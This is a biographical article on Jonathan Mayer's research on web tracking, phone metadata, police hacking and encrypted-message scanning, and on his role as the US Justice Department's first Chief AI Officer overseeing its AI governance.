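# Jonathan Mayer on AI in government and his work as the US Justice Department's first Chief AI Officer

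## 2009 to 2018: research on web tracking and surveillance, and first government posts

Jonathan Mayer is an American computer scientist and lawyer who teaches at Princeton University. In early 2024 he became the first Chief Science and Technology Advisor and Chief AI Officer of the US Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes, represents the government in court and oversees the FBI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required federal agencies to name a chief AI officer (CAIO) to coordinate their use of AI and manage its risks. Mayer's earlier research, little of which involved AI, was about what companies and police can learn about people through their computers and phones, and how the law limits this.

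Mayer studied computing and law at the same time. According to Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser*, he earned his bachelor's degree there in 2009, then a law degree (JD) in 2013 and a doctorate in 2018, both at Stanford. Stanford Law School's alumni notice, *Jonathan Mayer, JD ’12 (PhD ’18) is the Justice Department’s First AI Officer*, dates the law degree to 2012. The later date is more likely right, because Peter Swire (2013), a law professor who worked with Mayer at the time, congratulated him in August 2013 on receiving the degree "this year".

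Mayer also held three government jobs during these years, according to Jose Rascon, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk. Mayer was a technology advisor at the California Department of Justice from 2011 to 2012, chief technologist of the Enforcement Bureau at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2015 to 2017, and technology and law advisor to Senator Kamala Harris from 2017 to 2018. The FCC regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, and its Enforcement Bureau pursues those that break the rules. Mayer was chief technologist of that bureau, not the whole FCC. He joined Princeton's faculty in 2018.

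### Do Not Track

A web page usually loads material from several companies other than the site's owner, such as advertisements, visitor counters and sharing buttons. Each of these third parties can leave a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and sends back on later visits. An advertising network with content on thousands of sites can use its cookie to follow one browser across all of them. In 2010 Mayer and Arvind Narayanan, another Stanford researcher, argued for Do Not Track, in which the browser adds one line to every request it sends to signal that the user objects to tracking. They built prototypes and drafted a technical specification with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

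The signal works only if the company receiving it honors it, because the signal itself blocks nothing. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, asked a Tracking Protection Working Group of advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy advocates to define what honoring it meant. At an early meeting, Mayer told the others that he wanted to finish "in a few months", and they laughed, according to an account on the site of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

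By June 2013 the group had held 10 meetings and 78 conference calls and exchanged 7,148 emails, but it still hadn't agreed on what websites could collect. Mayer wanted users to control the collection of their browsing history. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), the industry's self-regulatory body, wanted rules about what companies did with the data after collecting it. According to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013), the DAA's proposal would have limited how companies kept the exact web addresses a user visited, but let them continue collecting and using general information about the user's presumed interests, such as travel. The group rejected that proposal in July and kept working from its own draft, though almost no one was satisfied with it.

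Mayer resigned two weeks later. In his letter, in the W3C's mailing-list archive (2013), he complained of "the absence of process," counting at least 23 open issues and saying that the chairs had set aside the July deadline on their own authority.

The notes to the same letter also record the industry's objections to the draft. The American Association of Advertising Agencies thought it would undermine the business models behind online content. A representative of the Network Advertising Initiative, another trade group, expected it to hurt competition without any net gain in privacy. Yahoo's representative doubted that companies that depend on advertising would adopt it. This was the hardest objection to overcome, because a voluntary signal needs those companies to adopt it. Privacy advocates in the group also disliked the draft, but because they found it too weak.

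Mayer wrote a patch that would make Firefox block most third-party cookies by default, without needing advertisers' cooperation. Randall Rothenberg, who ran the Interactive Advertising Bureau, called him a "Bolshevik of the Internet world" and "anathema" to anyone earning a living from digital advertising.

One ally in the group disagreed with Mayer's decision to leave, replying that choosing the group's own draft over the DAA's was the most fundamental step toward resolution in two years of work and that this was the wrong moment to go. The DAA, Mayer's main opponent in the talks, soon reached the same conclusion as Mayer and left too. Its managing director, Lou Mastria, said in AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group* that the alliance no longer believed the group could produce a workable standard.

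### How Google got around Safari's cookie blocking

Apple's browser, Safari, already blocked third-party cookies by default, but two exceptions mattered here. Safari accepted a third party's cookie if it was sent in reply to a form that the browser had submitted. Once a company had one cookie in the browser, Safari also let the company add more.

In *Safari Trackers* (2012), a post on his blog Web Policy, Mayer showed how Google had used both exceptions. Google wanted to personalize advertisements on other companies' sites for people signed in to a Google account, so it had to pass their sign-in information from google.com to its advertising servers at doubleclick.net. In most browsers, an advertisement sent the browser to google.com and back, and doubleclick.net then stored a short-lived cookie containing the encrypted account number. Safari would have blocked that cookie, so Google's server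 sent Safari an invisible form and a script that submitted it automatically. Safari then accepted the cookie. Once one doubleclick.net cookie was in place, the second exception applied, and Google could also set its ordinary tracking cookie.

Mayer tested Google's server with 400 browser identifiers to verify that Safari received special treatment. In an automated crawl of the homepages of the 500 most popular US sites, he found Google's account-matching mechanism on 39. This was probably an undercount, since many sites carry less advertising on their homepages. He also browsed the *New York Times* in a fresh copy of Safari and then saw inferred interests listed in Google's advertising settings, which confirmed that the tracking cookie worked. He found that three smaller advertising companies used similar workarounds.

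AppleInsider reported that the *Wall Street Journal* published the finding in February 2012, after its technical adviser Ashkan Soltani had confirmed it. The confirmation was not entirely independent, because Mayer's post thanks Soltani for data that helped show how widespread the practice was. When Google responded, Mayer (2012) wrote a second post that distinguished four business practices the public debate had conflated.

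Mayer had deliberately kept law and policy out of his first post. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (2012), the US consumer protection regulator, based the legal case on Google's statement to Safari users that the browser's default setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of its advertising cookie. The FTC charged Google with violating an October 2011 order, which settled an earlier case about the social network Google Buzz and barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over the collection of their information. Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the agency had obtained for a violation of one of its orders. It admitted no liability, and one of the five commissioners dissented because of that denial. A federal court approved the settlement on November 16, 2012, the FTC announced.

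The FTC's release credits its own staff's investigation and does not mention Mayer, but his part in the case is fairly clear. The law blog Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves $22.5 Million Consent Decree to Settle Charges That Google Bypassed Safari Users' Privacy* noted that public scrutiny of the practice began with the *Journal* article, and the release describes the same mechanism that he had published, a temporary cookie that allowed the rest to be set. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted in eWeek's *Google $22.5M Settlement With FTC Over Privacy Criticized by Industry Group* (2012) that the settlement would "chill Internet innovation".

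### What telephone records reveal

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, including its collection of Americans' telephone records. Officials answered that the records were only metadata, meaning the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not the conversations. Mayer treated this as a testable factual dispute. From November 2013 he and Patrick Mutchler, a Stanford graduate student, asked volunteers to install an Android app called MetaPhone. The app sent the researchers the phone's call and text logs and information from the user's Facebook account.

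Mayer and Mutchler (2014), in *MetaPhone*, studied 546 participants, who had contacted 33,688 different numbers. They identified 18% of the numbers using the public directories of Yelp and Google Places. Even so, they found that 57% of participants had at least one call with a health service, 8% with a religious organization and 7% with a gun seller or repairer. To check this kind of inference, they guessed that people belonged to the religion they phoned most, and compared the guesses with Facebook profiles. They were right for 11 of 15 people.

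The researchers could infer more from patterns of calls. One participant had spoken with cardiologists, a pharmacy and the reporting line for a heart monitor, which suggested a heart condition that public sources confirmed. Another participant's calls to a rifle dealer and a manufacturer suggested gun ownership, which public sources also confirmed. The researchers left three other inferences unconfirmed, including one of multiple sclerosis, because they thought the subjects too sensitive to ask about.

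The full study, with the Stanford computer scientist John Mitchell as third author, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2016, after Mayer had joined the FCC. It drew on 823 volunteers, according to The Daily Dot, and on more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) explains the study's other main result, an estimate that NSA analysts could examine the records of about 25,000 people by starting from a single phone. Analysts could examine the records of everyone within two "hops" of a suspect, meaning the people the suspect had called and the people those people had called.

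The researchers conceded that they had relied on a "small and unrepresentative dataset", in a passage that Boing Boing (2016) quotes. People who install a privacy researcher's app don't represent the whole country, so the percentages and the 25,000 figure are rough. But a few confirmed cases are enough to support the central claim that call records can reveal an illness or a gun in the house, and the researchers inferred such facts with what they called "relatively rudimentary" machine learning.

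### When police hacking needs a warrant

*Government Hacking*, Mayer's 2018 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, is about investigators using software to get past the protections on a suspect's device and take data directly from it. He published it while working in Harris's office and stated that the views were his alone. He thought the practice could be legitimate and effective, and he wanted to know what permission it required.

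The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police ordinarily need a warrant, which a judge grants on probable cause, to use any investigative method that counts as a search. The amendment gives judges no oversight of other methods. Courts treat physically opening a device as a search. When police obtain records from a phone or internet company, courts ask what kind of data they are, and have mostly left metadata unprotected. Hacking falls between these two lines of cases because it takes data from the device itself, usually without anyone touching it. About half of the federal district courts that had considered the question concluded that hacking was not necessarily a search.

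Federal prosecutors had argued for that result. In their view, whether hacking is a search depends on the data it returns, so retrieving only an internet address, which is metadata, is not a search. Mayer built the best case he could for this position before rejecting it. Some courts, for instance, had allowed police to track a phone's location without a warrant, reasoning that officers could have followed the suspect in the street. On this argument, hacking for an internet address likewise only replaces a routine request to the suspect's internet provider, and requiring a warrant would reward criminals for hiding their identity online. Mayer thought this had the law backward, because people gain constitutional protection when they take steps to protect their privacy, such as holding a conversation indoors.

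Under Mayer's own rule, breaking through a device's security is a search, whatever data comes out. He drew support from the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*, which generally required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and from an appeals court ruling that protects email held by a provider. He reasoned that if people have a protected interest in their data on a company's server, they surely have one in data on their own computer at home. He also argued that the usual reason for leaving metadata unprotected does not apply, because it assumes that people willingly gave the information to someone else, and a hacked suspect has not done so.

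He also worried that a rule based only on the data would let the government search millions of computers with software that reports back only when it finds illegal files, because courts have held that nobody has a privacy interest in contraband. Mayer returned to the automatic detection of illegal files in his later research on encrypted messages.

The Justice Department had taken both sides on whether government hacking required a warrant. Its computer crime section had advised getting one since at least 2002. In one early group of cases, prosecutors formally accepted that hacking was a search, then withdrew the concession once courts began to rule otherwise. In a 2007 investigation of bomb threats against a high school, the FBI applied for a warrant but declined to concede that it needed one.

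Mayer went further and argued that hacking should always require what scholars call a super-warrant, the stricter kind that police need for a wiretap. To get one, investigators must show that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail, describe exactly what they are looking for, accept a firm time limit and collect as little irrelevant information as possible. His reasons included the risk to bystanders. A 2013 FBI operation had reached users of a lawful email service, and thousands of innocent people may never have learned of it, because the bureau notified only those it later identified.

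This part of the argument is weaker than the first. Mayer acknowledged that the law was unsettled outside a few situations, such as switching on a camera or microphone, and he based the broader proposal on policy. He could fairly say that requiring an ordinary warrant puts little burden on investigators, because they usually have probable cause by the time they have singled out a target. Having to show that other methods would fail is a heavier burden, deliberately so, because he wanted to push police toward serving warrants on technology companies or seizing devices openly. Eldar Haber's *The Law of the Trojan Horse* (2023) goes further, proposing an almost absolute moratorium on police hacking until lawmakers regulate it. Mayer's proposal would let police hacking continue under rules that judges already apply to wiretaps.

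## 2019 to 2023: research on detecting illegal images in encrypted messages

Online services find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) largely by comparing their users' images with a list of images investigators already know. In the United States, they report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received about 32 million reports in 2022, more than 31.8 million of them from online services, according to the *End-to-end encryption position statement* (2023) from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

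End-to-end encryption prevents the company carrying a message from making this comparison, because only the sender and the recipient can read the message. NCMEC estimated that it would lose 80% of its reports, or 25 million, if the services that send it the most reports made such encryption the default.

Mayer's earlier research was mostly about limiting surveillance. In 2019 he began to study whether a company could detect illegal images in encrypted messages while keeping every other message private. He helped design such a system, then publicly warned against it.

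### Two kinds of hash

Matching software compares images by their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the files. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are almost certainly identical. Sarah Scheffler and Mayer put the chance of an accidental match at about 1 in 10<sup>38</sup> in *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* (2023). But changing even one pixel produces a completely different cryptographic hash, so this kind of hash can't be used to recognize a copy that someone has resized or saved in another format.

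A perceptual hash changes little or not at all when a picture is altered in ways that leave it looking much the same to a person. NCMEC adopted one called PhotoDNA in 2008, and services still use it widely. Software usually compares two perceptual hashes by counting the positions where they differ. For example, the hashes 10110010 and 10110011 differ in one of eight positions, so a service that allows up to two differences would treat them as a match. Real hashes are much longer. Allowing some differences lets a service catch altered copies, but it also means that two unrelated pictures will occasionally match.

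### Mayer's first proposal

In October 2019 the US Attorney General, the acting Homeland Security Secretary and officials from Britain and Australia asked Facebook to pause its plans to encrypt its messaging services. Three days later, in *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, Mayer (2019) disputed the assumptions behind the request that moderation is impossible under end-to-end encryption and that it raises the same problems as giving police access to messages. Mayer thought that people who would never agree about police access might still agree about some forms of moderation.

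He sketched a simple design for detecting known images. The messaging app would carry a compressed copy of the list of hashes and check every image the user sent or received. If it found a possible match, it would automatically send the unencrypted message to the company for review. He pointed out that a false match would therefore disclose private content that nobody had identified as harmful. He also suggested that the app might check a hash against a list on the company's server without revealing the hash, much as Google and Cloudflare already let people check whether their passwords had leaked.

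Mayer had visited NCMEC's headquarters and wrote respectfully of its staff and the police who investigate these crimes. But he was "not yet advocating for or against" any of the designs, and said he did not know whether an acceptable one existed.

### The 2021 matching system

Anunay Kulshrestha, a Princeton graduate student, worked with Mayer to develop the idea of checking a list on the server. Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021), in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference, designed and tested several versions. Some put the list on the user's device, for cases where the list can be public. Lists of CSAM hashes are normally secret, because publishing them would help offenders avoid detection, so the versions that keep the list on the server matter more here. They work roughly as follows:

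1. The company stores the hashes of known illegal images on its server.
2. When someone sends an image, the app computes the image's perceptual hash on the device.
3. The app and the server carry out a two-party computation, a cryptographic procedure that combines two secret inputs without revealing either one to the other side. Here it tests whether the image's hash is close enough to any hash on the list.
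4. The company learns whether there was a match. If there was none, it learns nothing else about the image. The user learns neither the result nor what is on the list.

Scheffler and Mayer later called the protection this gives users "partial client privacy", because the encryption still protects every message that doesn't match. Under "full client privacy", the company would learn nothing new about any message.

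Kulshrestha and Mayer judged their designs practical for mobile phones, with a limited additional risk of missing images. *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (2021) gives less encouraging figures for the version that tolerates small differences between hashes. One check against a list of a million images took about 27 seconds, and the system missed almost 17% of slightly altered images. The paper proposes a different method, which would warn users about abusive images on their own devices, but it still describes the Princeton system as the best of its kind.

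The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, raised a more basic objection in *Outside Looking In* (2021), arguing that even learning that a message does not match gives an outsider information about a private conversation. It also cited a study in which 84% of reported CSAM images had been reported only once, which suggests that much of the material is new and so absent from any list. CDT preferred reports from recipients, with cryptographic proof of who sent the message, and analysis of metadata. Mayer had reason to be wary of metadata analysis. His study of telephone records had shown how much metadata can reveal, and in 2019 he warned that keeping metadata for all messages would have "a significant privacy impact".

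### Apple's plan and Mayer's warning

In August 2021 Apple announced a similar system for photographs stored in iCloud, its online storage service. The user's device would hash each photograph with NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash function. Apple would be able to decrypt the matching results only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, Apple would then check a derived version of each matching image against the list with a second, independent hash before showing it to a human reviewer.

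Later that month, Kulshrestha and Mayer published an op-ed in the *Washington Post*, *We built a system like Apple's to flag child sexual abuse material*. CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, described their system and Apple's as nearly identical. In the op-ed, Kulshrestha and Mayer concluded that the technology was dangerous and explained that they had already warned against their own design in their research paper.

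They mainly argued that nothing in the design limits it to images of child abuse. The cryptography works the same way for any list of images, so a company could add political material, by choice or because a government demanded it. Users could not tell, because the list is secret. The researchers also worried that false matches could expose innocent people to investigation, and that malicious users could cause such matches deliberately.

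The worry about governments had some basis, since CDT pointed to some evidence that scanning on users' devices was already being used for political censorship in China. Mayer had raised a similar concern about mass searches for illegal files in his earlier article on police hacking.

Child-protection groups have answered this kind of criticism, though not the op-ed itself. The child-protection coalition ECLAG has replied that detection technology "doesn't 'read' messages" and only compares fingerprints or flags suspected material for review, as quoted in *Fact checking of top 9 claims on CSA Regulation* (2023) by EDRi, a European digital rights network that opposes scanning. In *Separating fact from fiction*, Dan Sexton argues that the detection tools cannot be used for mass surveillance and do not break encryption. Sexton is chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British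 charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images.

ECLAG's description is accurate if the list contains only what it is supposed to, but it doesn't answer the op-ed's main point, that outsiders cannot check this. Apple's safeguards were a better answer. A human reviewer would notice if a matching image showed a protest, and Apple had proposed letting an outside auditor confirm that the list contained only hashes from child-safety groups. Both safeguards work as long as Apple is free to resist, but they are much weaker if a government can order the company to change the list and report the results.

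The critics' position also has a drawback. If NCMEC's estimate is even roughly right, encrypting messages without replacing matching would eliminate millions of reports a year, some of which lead to abusers. Kulshrestha and Mayer had started their research because they took this problem seriously.

Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

### How many innocent images would match

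In a 2023 survey, Mayer and Scheffler, who was then also at Princeton, reviewed the research on moderating encrypted services. They illustrated the problem of false matches with WhatsApp, whose users shared an estimated 4.5 billion harmless images a day in 2017. The lowest error rate they knew of for a perceptual hash was 3 in 100 million, about what Apple claimed for NeuralHash. At that rate, WhatsApp's images would produce about 135 false matches a day. A cryptographic hash would not be expected to produce one in the age of the universe.

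The result depends almost entirely on the error rate, and published estimates of that rate differ greatly. The table applies several of them to the same 4.5 billion images.

| False match rate | Source | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Highest estimate cited by Scheffler and Mayer | 4.5 million a day |
| 1 in 10 million | Another estimate cited by Scheffler and Mayer | 450 a day |
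| 3 in 100 million | Lowest estimate known to Scheffler and Mayer | 135 a day |
| 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100 billion | eSafety | One every 11 to 22 days |

eSafety's figure is at least 1,500 times lower than the best rate Scheffler and Mayer knew of. If eSafety is right, accidental matches are a minor problem that a few human reviewers could handle. If the true rate is closer to 1 in 1,000, no company could review them all.

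Apple's threshold of 30 matches would also have greatly reduced false reports. At 3 errors per 100 million images, someone with 10,000 photographs has about a 0.03% chance of even one false match, and almost no chance of 30 if the errors are independent. They may not be, because people often take many similar pictures. A threshold also makes the system miss anyone with only a few illegal images. The figure of 135 therefore best describes a system that reports every match, as in Mayer's 2019 sketch.

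Even a correct match may lead investigators to someone who is not an abuser. EDRi cites a Meta estimate, from a sample of 150 accounts reported to NCMEC, that 75% of the users did not intend to harm a child and shared the material for other reasons, such as outrage or poor humor.

### Letting the public check the list

Scheffler and Mayer surveyed 119 relevant papers, chosen from more than 5,000. In 82 of the designs, users had to trust something the company held or promised. Only four of those 82 designs included a concrete way to check it.

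Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, tried to fill this gap with three additions to systems like Apple's and their own:

- Several child-safety groups would have to approve the list with a joint cryptographic signature, so the company could not secretly add hashes of its own.
- The company could prove that a particular lawful image was not on the list without revealing the rest of it. A newspaper could ask about a famous protest photograph, for example.
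- People whose images the system had wrongly matched would eventually learn of it. The delay would give investigators time to work before a suspect found out.

These additions address much of the op-ed's objection that users cannot check the list. A company acting alone could no longer change the list unnoticed, and a government would have to pressure several organizations, ideally in different countries. The second addition is weaker because it can only clear images that someone thinks to ask about.

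The public would still have to trust the child-safety groups, whose secret lists it cannot inspect. Telling people about a false match doesn't prevent the match or undo the exposure of a private picture. None of this would satisfy CDT, which objects to the company learning anything at all. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledged that technology alone cannot fully settle whether the list and the software deserve trust.

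Mayer was still cautious in 2023. In the survey, he and Scheffler endorsed no design. They were especially concerned about systems that disclose users' content, which they did not think offered "sufficient assurances of trustworthiness for deployment". They flatly rejected proposals to send the company the hash of every message, because the company could then hash any political meme and find out who had shared it.

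Scheffler and Mayer were more comfortable with systems that alert only the user. Apple's Communication Safety feature, for instance, detects nude pictures in children's messages on the device without informing Apple. Such a system can protect a child who receives an unwanted picture, but it won't report two adults exchanging illegal ones. They also warned that a small change to the software could make it report to the company. They still hoped that more research would produce better compromises between moderation and privacy.

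### Scanning laws in Europe and Britain

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to detect child sexual abuse. An order would require evidence of a significant risk that people were using the service for abuse. Educated Guesswork's *End-to-End Encryption and the EU's new proposed CSAM Regulation* argued that almost any major service would meet this test simply because of its size.

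The proposal covered known images, new images and attempts to solicit children. Mayer's matching systems could help only with known images. Detecting the other two generally requires machine-learning classifiers, and Scheffler and Mayer found that classifiers in the research they reviewed typically had false positive rates of 1% to 10%. Those classifiers performed many tasks, including spam filtering, so the range is only a rough guide. But even a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 45 million of WhatsApp's 4.5 billion daily images. In November 2025, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory detection orders and left scanning voluntary.

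Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use approved technology to find CSAM, even in private messages. While the bill was before Parliament, the government said that Ofcom could use this power only where it was technically feasible. Scanning on users' devices remained highly controversial among security experts and digital rights activists, according to ISD's *Online Safety Regulation and Private Online Communications* (2025). The report also noted that services had already widely adopted less intrusive methods, including metadata analysis and the verified user reports that Mayer had described in 2019.

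## 2024 to 2026: rules for the Justice Department's own use of AI

In late January 2024, Mayer joined the Justice Department, whose arguments about police hacking he had rejected in the *Yale Law Journal*. He committed to stay at least 12 months and planned to return to Princeton afterward, according to Princeton Engineering's *Justice Department designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology*. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the appointment on February 22.

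The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer to Serve* describes the two jobs Mayer held at once. As Chief Science and Technology Advisor, he was to advise Garland and other leaders on cybersecurity, AI and other new technology, and help the department recruit technical experts. As Chief AI Officer, he was to coordinate work on AI within the department and with other agencies, and lead a new Emerging Technology Board (ETB).

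Both jobs were in the Office of Legal Policy, which develops the department's major policies and advises its two most senior officials. The chief information officer, in another part of the department, remained responsible for computer systems and data. Mayer would help decide whether others could use the department's AI systems, but he would not run the systems himself.

When Mayer arrived, the department publicly listed 15 uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *DOJ picks Princeton computer scientist as its chief AI officer*. They included machine translation at the FBI and software that detects gunshots at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The real number was almost certainly much higher, judging by the department's next count.

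### How a new AI tool would get approved

In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-24-10, a memo that set minimum rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The strictest rules applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, meaning uses that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. For each of these uses, an agency had to adopt extra safeguards, get a waiver or stop using the AI.

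In October 2024, the Department of Justice published its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, which explains how the department intended to follow the memo. The plan has no named author, so it is evidence of the powers the department gave Mayer's office, not of his personal opinions.

Twenty parts of the department had seats on the ETB. Some, such as the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the US Marshals Service, were likely to want AI for investigations. Others, such as the Civil Rights Division and the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties, were more likely to object. Mayer chaired the board unless the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, attended. The board advised on individual uses of AI, but the CAIO made the decisions.

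Suppose an FBI office wanted to buy a program that compares a suspect's face in security camera footage with a database of photographs. Under the plan, the program would go through these steps:

1. The FBI would report it for the AI use case inventory, the list of its AI uses that a federal agency must publish each year. The bureau would also give its opinion on whether the program affected rights or safety. To catch anything that offices failed to report, the ETB would search purchasing, IT and privacy records.
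2. The ETB would review the FBI's answer and discuss it with the bureau, and then Mayer would classify the program. M-24-10 listed uses that agencies should presume to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and the department would make an exception only if unusual facts made a use much less risky than normal. Facial recognition had little chance of an exception. The department already counted it among the sensitive uses that might need their own policies, and was working on a final policy to replace an interim one from December 2023.
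3. The FBI would complete an impact assessment, a written review of the program's likely effects and risks. The department modeled this step on its existing privacy reviews, and its privacy office would coordinate it.
4. The department would measure how well the program worked in real-world conditions. For facial recognition, this could mean counting how often it suggested the wrong person when given the blurry images that investigators often have.
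5. If the FBI could not meet one of the minimum rules, Mayer could grant a waiver. He would have to record his reasons and certify the waiver to OMB. The department wanted to grant as few as possible.
6. If the program neither met the rules nor had a waiver, Mayer would order the FBI to suspend its introduction, or to stop using it if it was already in service.

The FBI would have to report any significant change to the program, such as connecting it to a much larger database, and the department would then classify the program again. The department also promised to publish, "to the greatest extent possible", evidence of how particular uses met the rules.

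On paper this was a strong system, mainly because in the last step an official outside the FBI could order the bureau to stop using a tool.

### Limits of the plan

The department postponed much of the work until 2025. In 2024 it aimed to complete impact assessments only for the uses it considered most important, and to run pilot tests on a selection. It expected to need the extensions that M-24-10 allowed. A facial recognition program already in use could therefore have remained so well into 2025 before anyone at the department tested it.

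Most of the department's AI systems were also commercial products, and it generally had no access to their code, models or data. Officials could still run a program on test photographs and count its mistakes, but without the training data they would find it harder to work out why it made them or where else it might fail. Mayer and Kulshrestha had raised a similar objection in their work on encrypted messages, that users could not check a company's secret list of images. The ETB planned to look for ways to get more access through purchasing contracts.

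Mayer's power to stop a use of AI was also limited, because the plan placed the CAIO and the ETB under a federal law that gives the Attorney General control of almost all the department's functions. If the FBI objected to an order from Mayer, Attorney General Garland could overrule him. This arrangement is normal for the department, but it meant that Mayer's authority over the FBI depended on the support of the department's political leaders.

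The department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, found other problems in December 2024. Congress had ordered an audit of how the FBI and the DEA's small intelligence office were adopting AI and what was slowing them down. The *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that both were still at an early stage.

The FBI had run an AI Ethics Council since 2021. Between January 2022 and July 2024, the council approved 20 uses, in an average of 40 days each. But during 2024 the FBI paused all but urgent reviews, because M-24-10 and other new rules had changed what it needed to check. By July, 17 uses had been waiting for an average of 173 days, and the council had approved only one that year. The FBI planned to resume reviews in January 2025.

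An ordinary request for the hypothetical facial recognition program could therefore have become stuck inside the FBI. At least for a while, rules meant to strengthen the review of AI had largely stopped an existing review. They don't explain the whole backlog, because the oldest request had been waiting for 302 days and so must have reached the FBI in 2023, months before OMB issued the memo.

FBI staff also told the auditors that vendors sometimes build AI into their products without saying so clearly. To be certain whether a product contained AI, the bureau would need a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, but few vendors supplied one. FBI employees could therefore be using AI without knowing it, and so fail to report it for the inventory. The FBI was better placed to evaluate facial recognition than most other AI, because it already worked with the National Institute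 of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory, to test the accuracy of some systems.

The auditors were more concerned that the DEA's intelligence office used too little AI than too much. The office's one AI tool, supplied by another intelligence agency, summarized foreign reports about drugs. Its staff reviewed thousands of investigative reports each month and produced about 800 intelligence products without automation. The auditors recommended that the DEA work out where AI could help. The DEA and FBI accepted all five of the audit's recommendations, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on DEA's and FBI's Efforts* (2024).

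In an annual report on the department's main challenges, the Inspector General gave the department some credit for creating Mayer's post but criticized it for not updating its public AI strategy, as CDO Magazine's *OIG Flags US Justice Department's Outdated AI Strategy* (2024) reported.

### Hiring technical experts

By October 2024 Mayer led a new team of technologists in the Office of Legal Policy, which advised leaders across the department. The team was assessing the department's existing technical skills and seeking new legal powers to hire. The Civil Rights Division had appointed its first chief technologist, to work on discrimination involving AI, and the Antitrust Division was adding data scientists. But the department acknowledged in its compliance plan that a lack of money and its existing hiring powers limited how many AI specialists it could employ.

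Mayer seems to have said very little about any of this in public while in office. When the think tank CSIS held a symposium on AI in the Justice Department in October 2024, his senior adviser, Rebecca White, represented his office on the governance panel, according to the agenda in *Symposium* (2024).

The closest thing to his own account is an interview with the Inspector General's auditors, who identified the official only as the department's CAIO, a post Mayer held at the time. He told them that recruiting and keeping technical staff was the department's biggest challenge in adopting AI. Its pay was far below what private companies offered for similar work. He said the department can attract lawyers partly because they get experience there that they could not get in private practice. It lacks that advantage with technologists, because everyday IT work is much the same anywhere.

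He also said the department was not using hiring powers it already had. Other agencies had used theirs to create a separate pay scale for cybersecurity jobs, which he considered a good example. He was more critical than the compliance plan, which presented the department's hiring powers mainly as a constraint. If he was right, the department could have improved its recruitment without waiting for Congress.

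FBI staff told the auditors about two problems that higher pay would not have solved: many people with the right skills fail the bureau's background checks, and employees who aren't agents have fewer chances of promotion.

The shortage matters especially to an agency that buys most of its AI. At a Princeton conference in October 2024, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued that officials without technical expertise struggle to judge companies' claims about their products, and that policy can then turn into a negotiation among companies. He also thought that ignorance leads to overly broad rules, such as treating every use of facial recognition as bad, according to Princeton CITP's *Tech Policy* (2024). Felten works in Mayer's field, but there is no record of Mayer endorsing these views.

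### Mayer's departure and the new rules

In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, as GAO, Congress's audit agency, has noted. Mayer's minimum 12-month term ended the same month. He is now an associate professor at Princeton, and his faculty profile there, *Jonathan Mayer*, lists the Justice Department among his previous government jobs.

It is unclear exactly when Mayer left. A note added later to Werner's *U.S. Justice Department Appoints Chief Science and AI Advisor* (2024) mentions an April 2025 trade press report that the post might be vacant, which is weak evidence that he left by early 2025.

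It is also unclear who succeeded him. Someone held the title for at least part of 2025, since the Department of Justice's *Fiscal Year 2025 Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026) mentions working with an unnamed CAIO that year. By June 2026 the department was advertising Mayer's two jobs as a single position, still in the Office of Legal Policy. The CAIO had reported to the Deputy Attorney General in 2024, but the advertised position would ordinarily report to the head of the Office of Legal Policy, a less senior official.

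OMB replaced M-24-10 with memo M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. The Trump administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, to make government work better and the country more competitive. Denford, Dawson and Desouza warned in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026) that this approach might produce uneven results across agencies.

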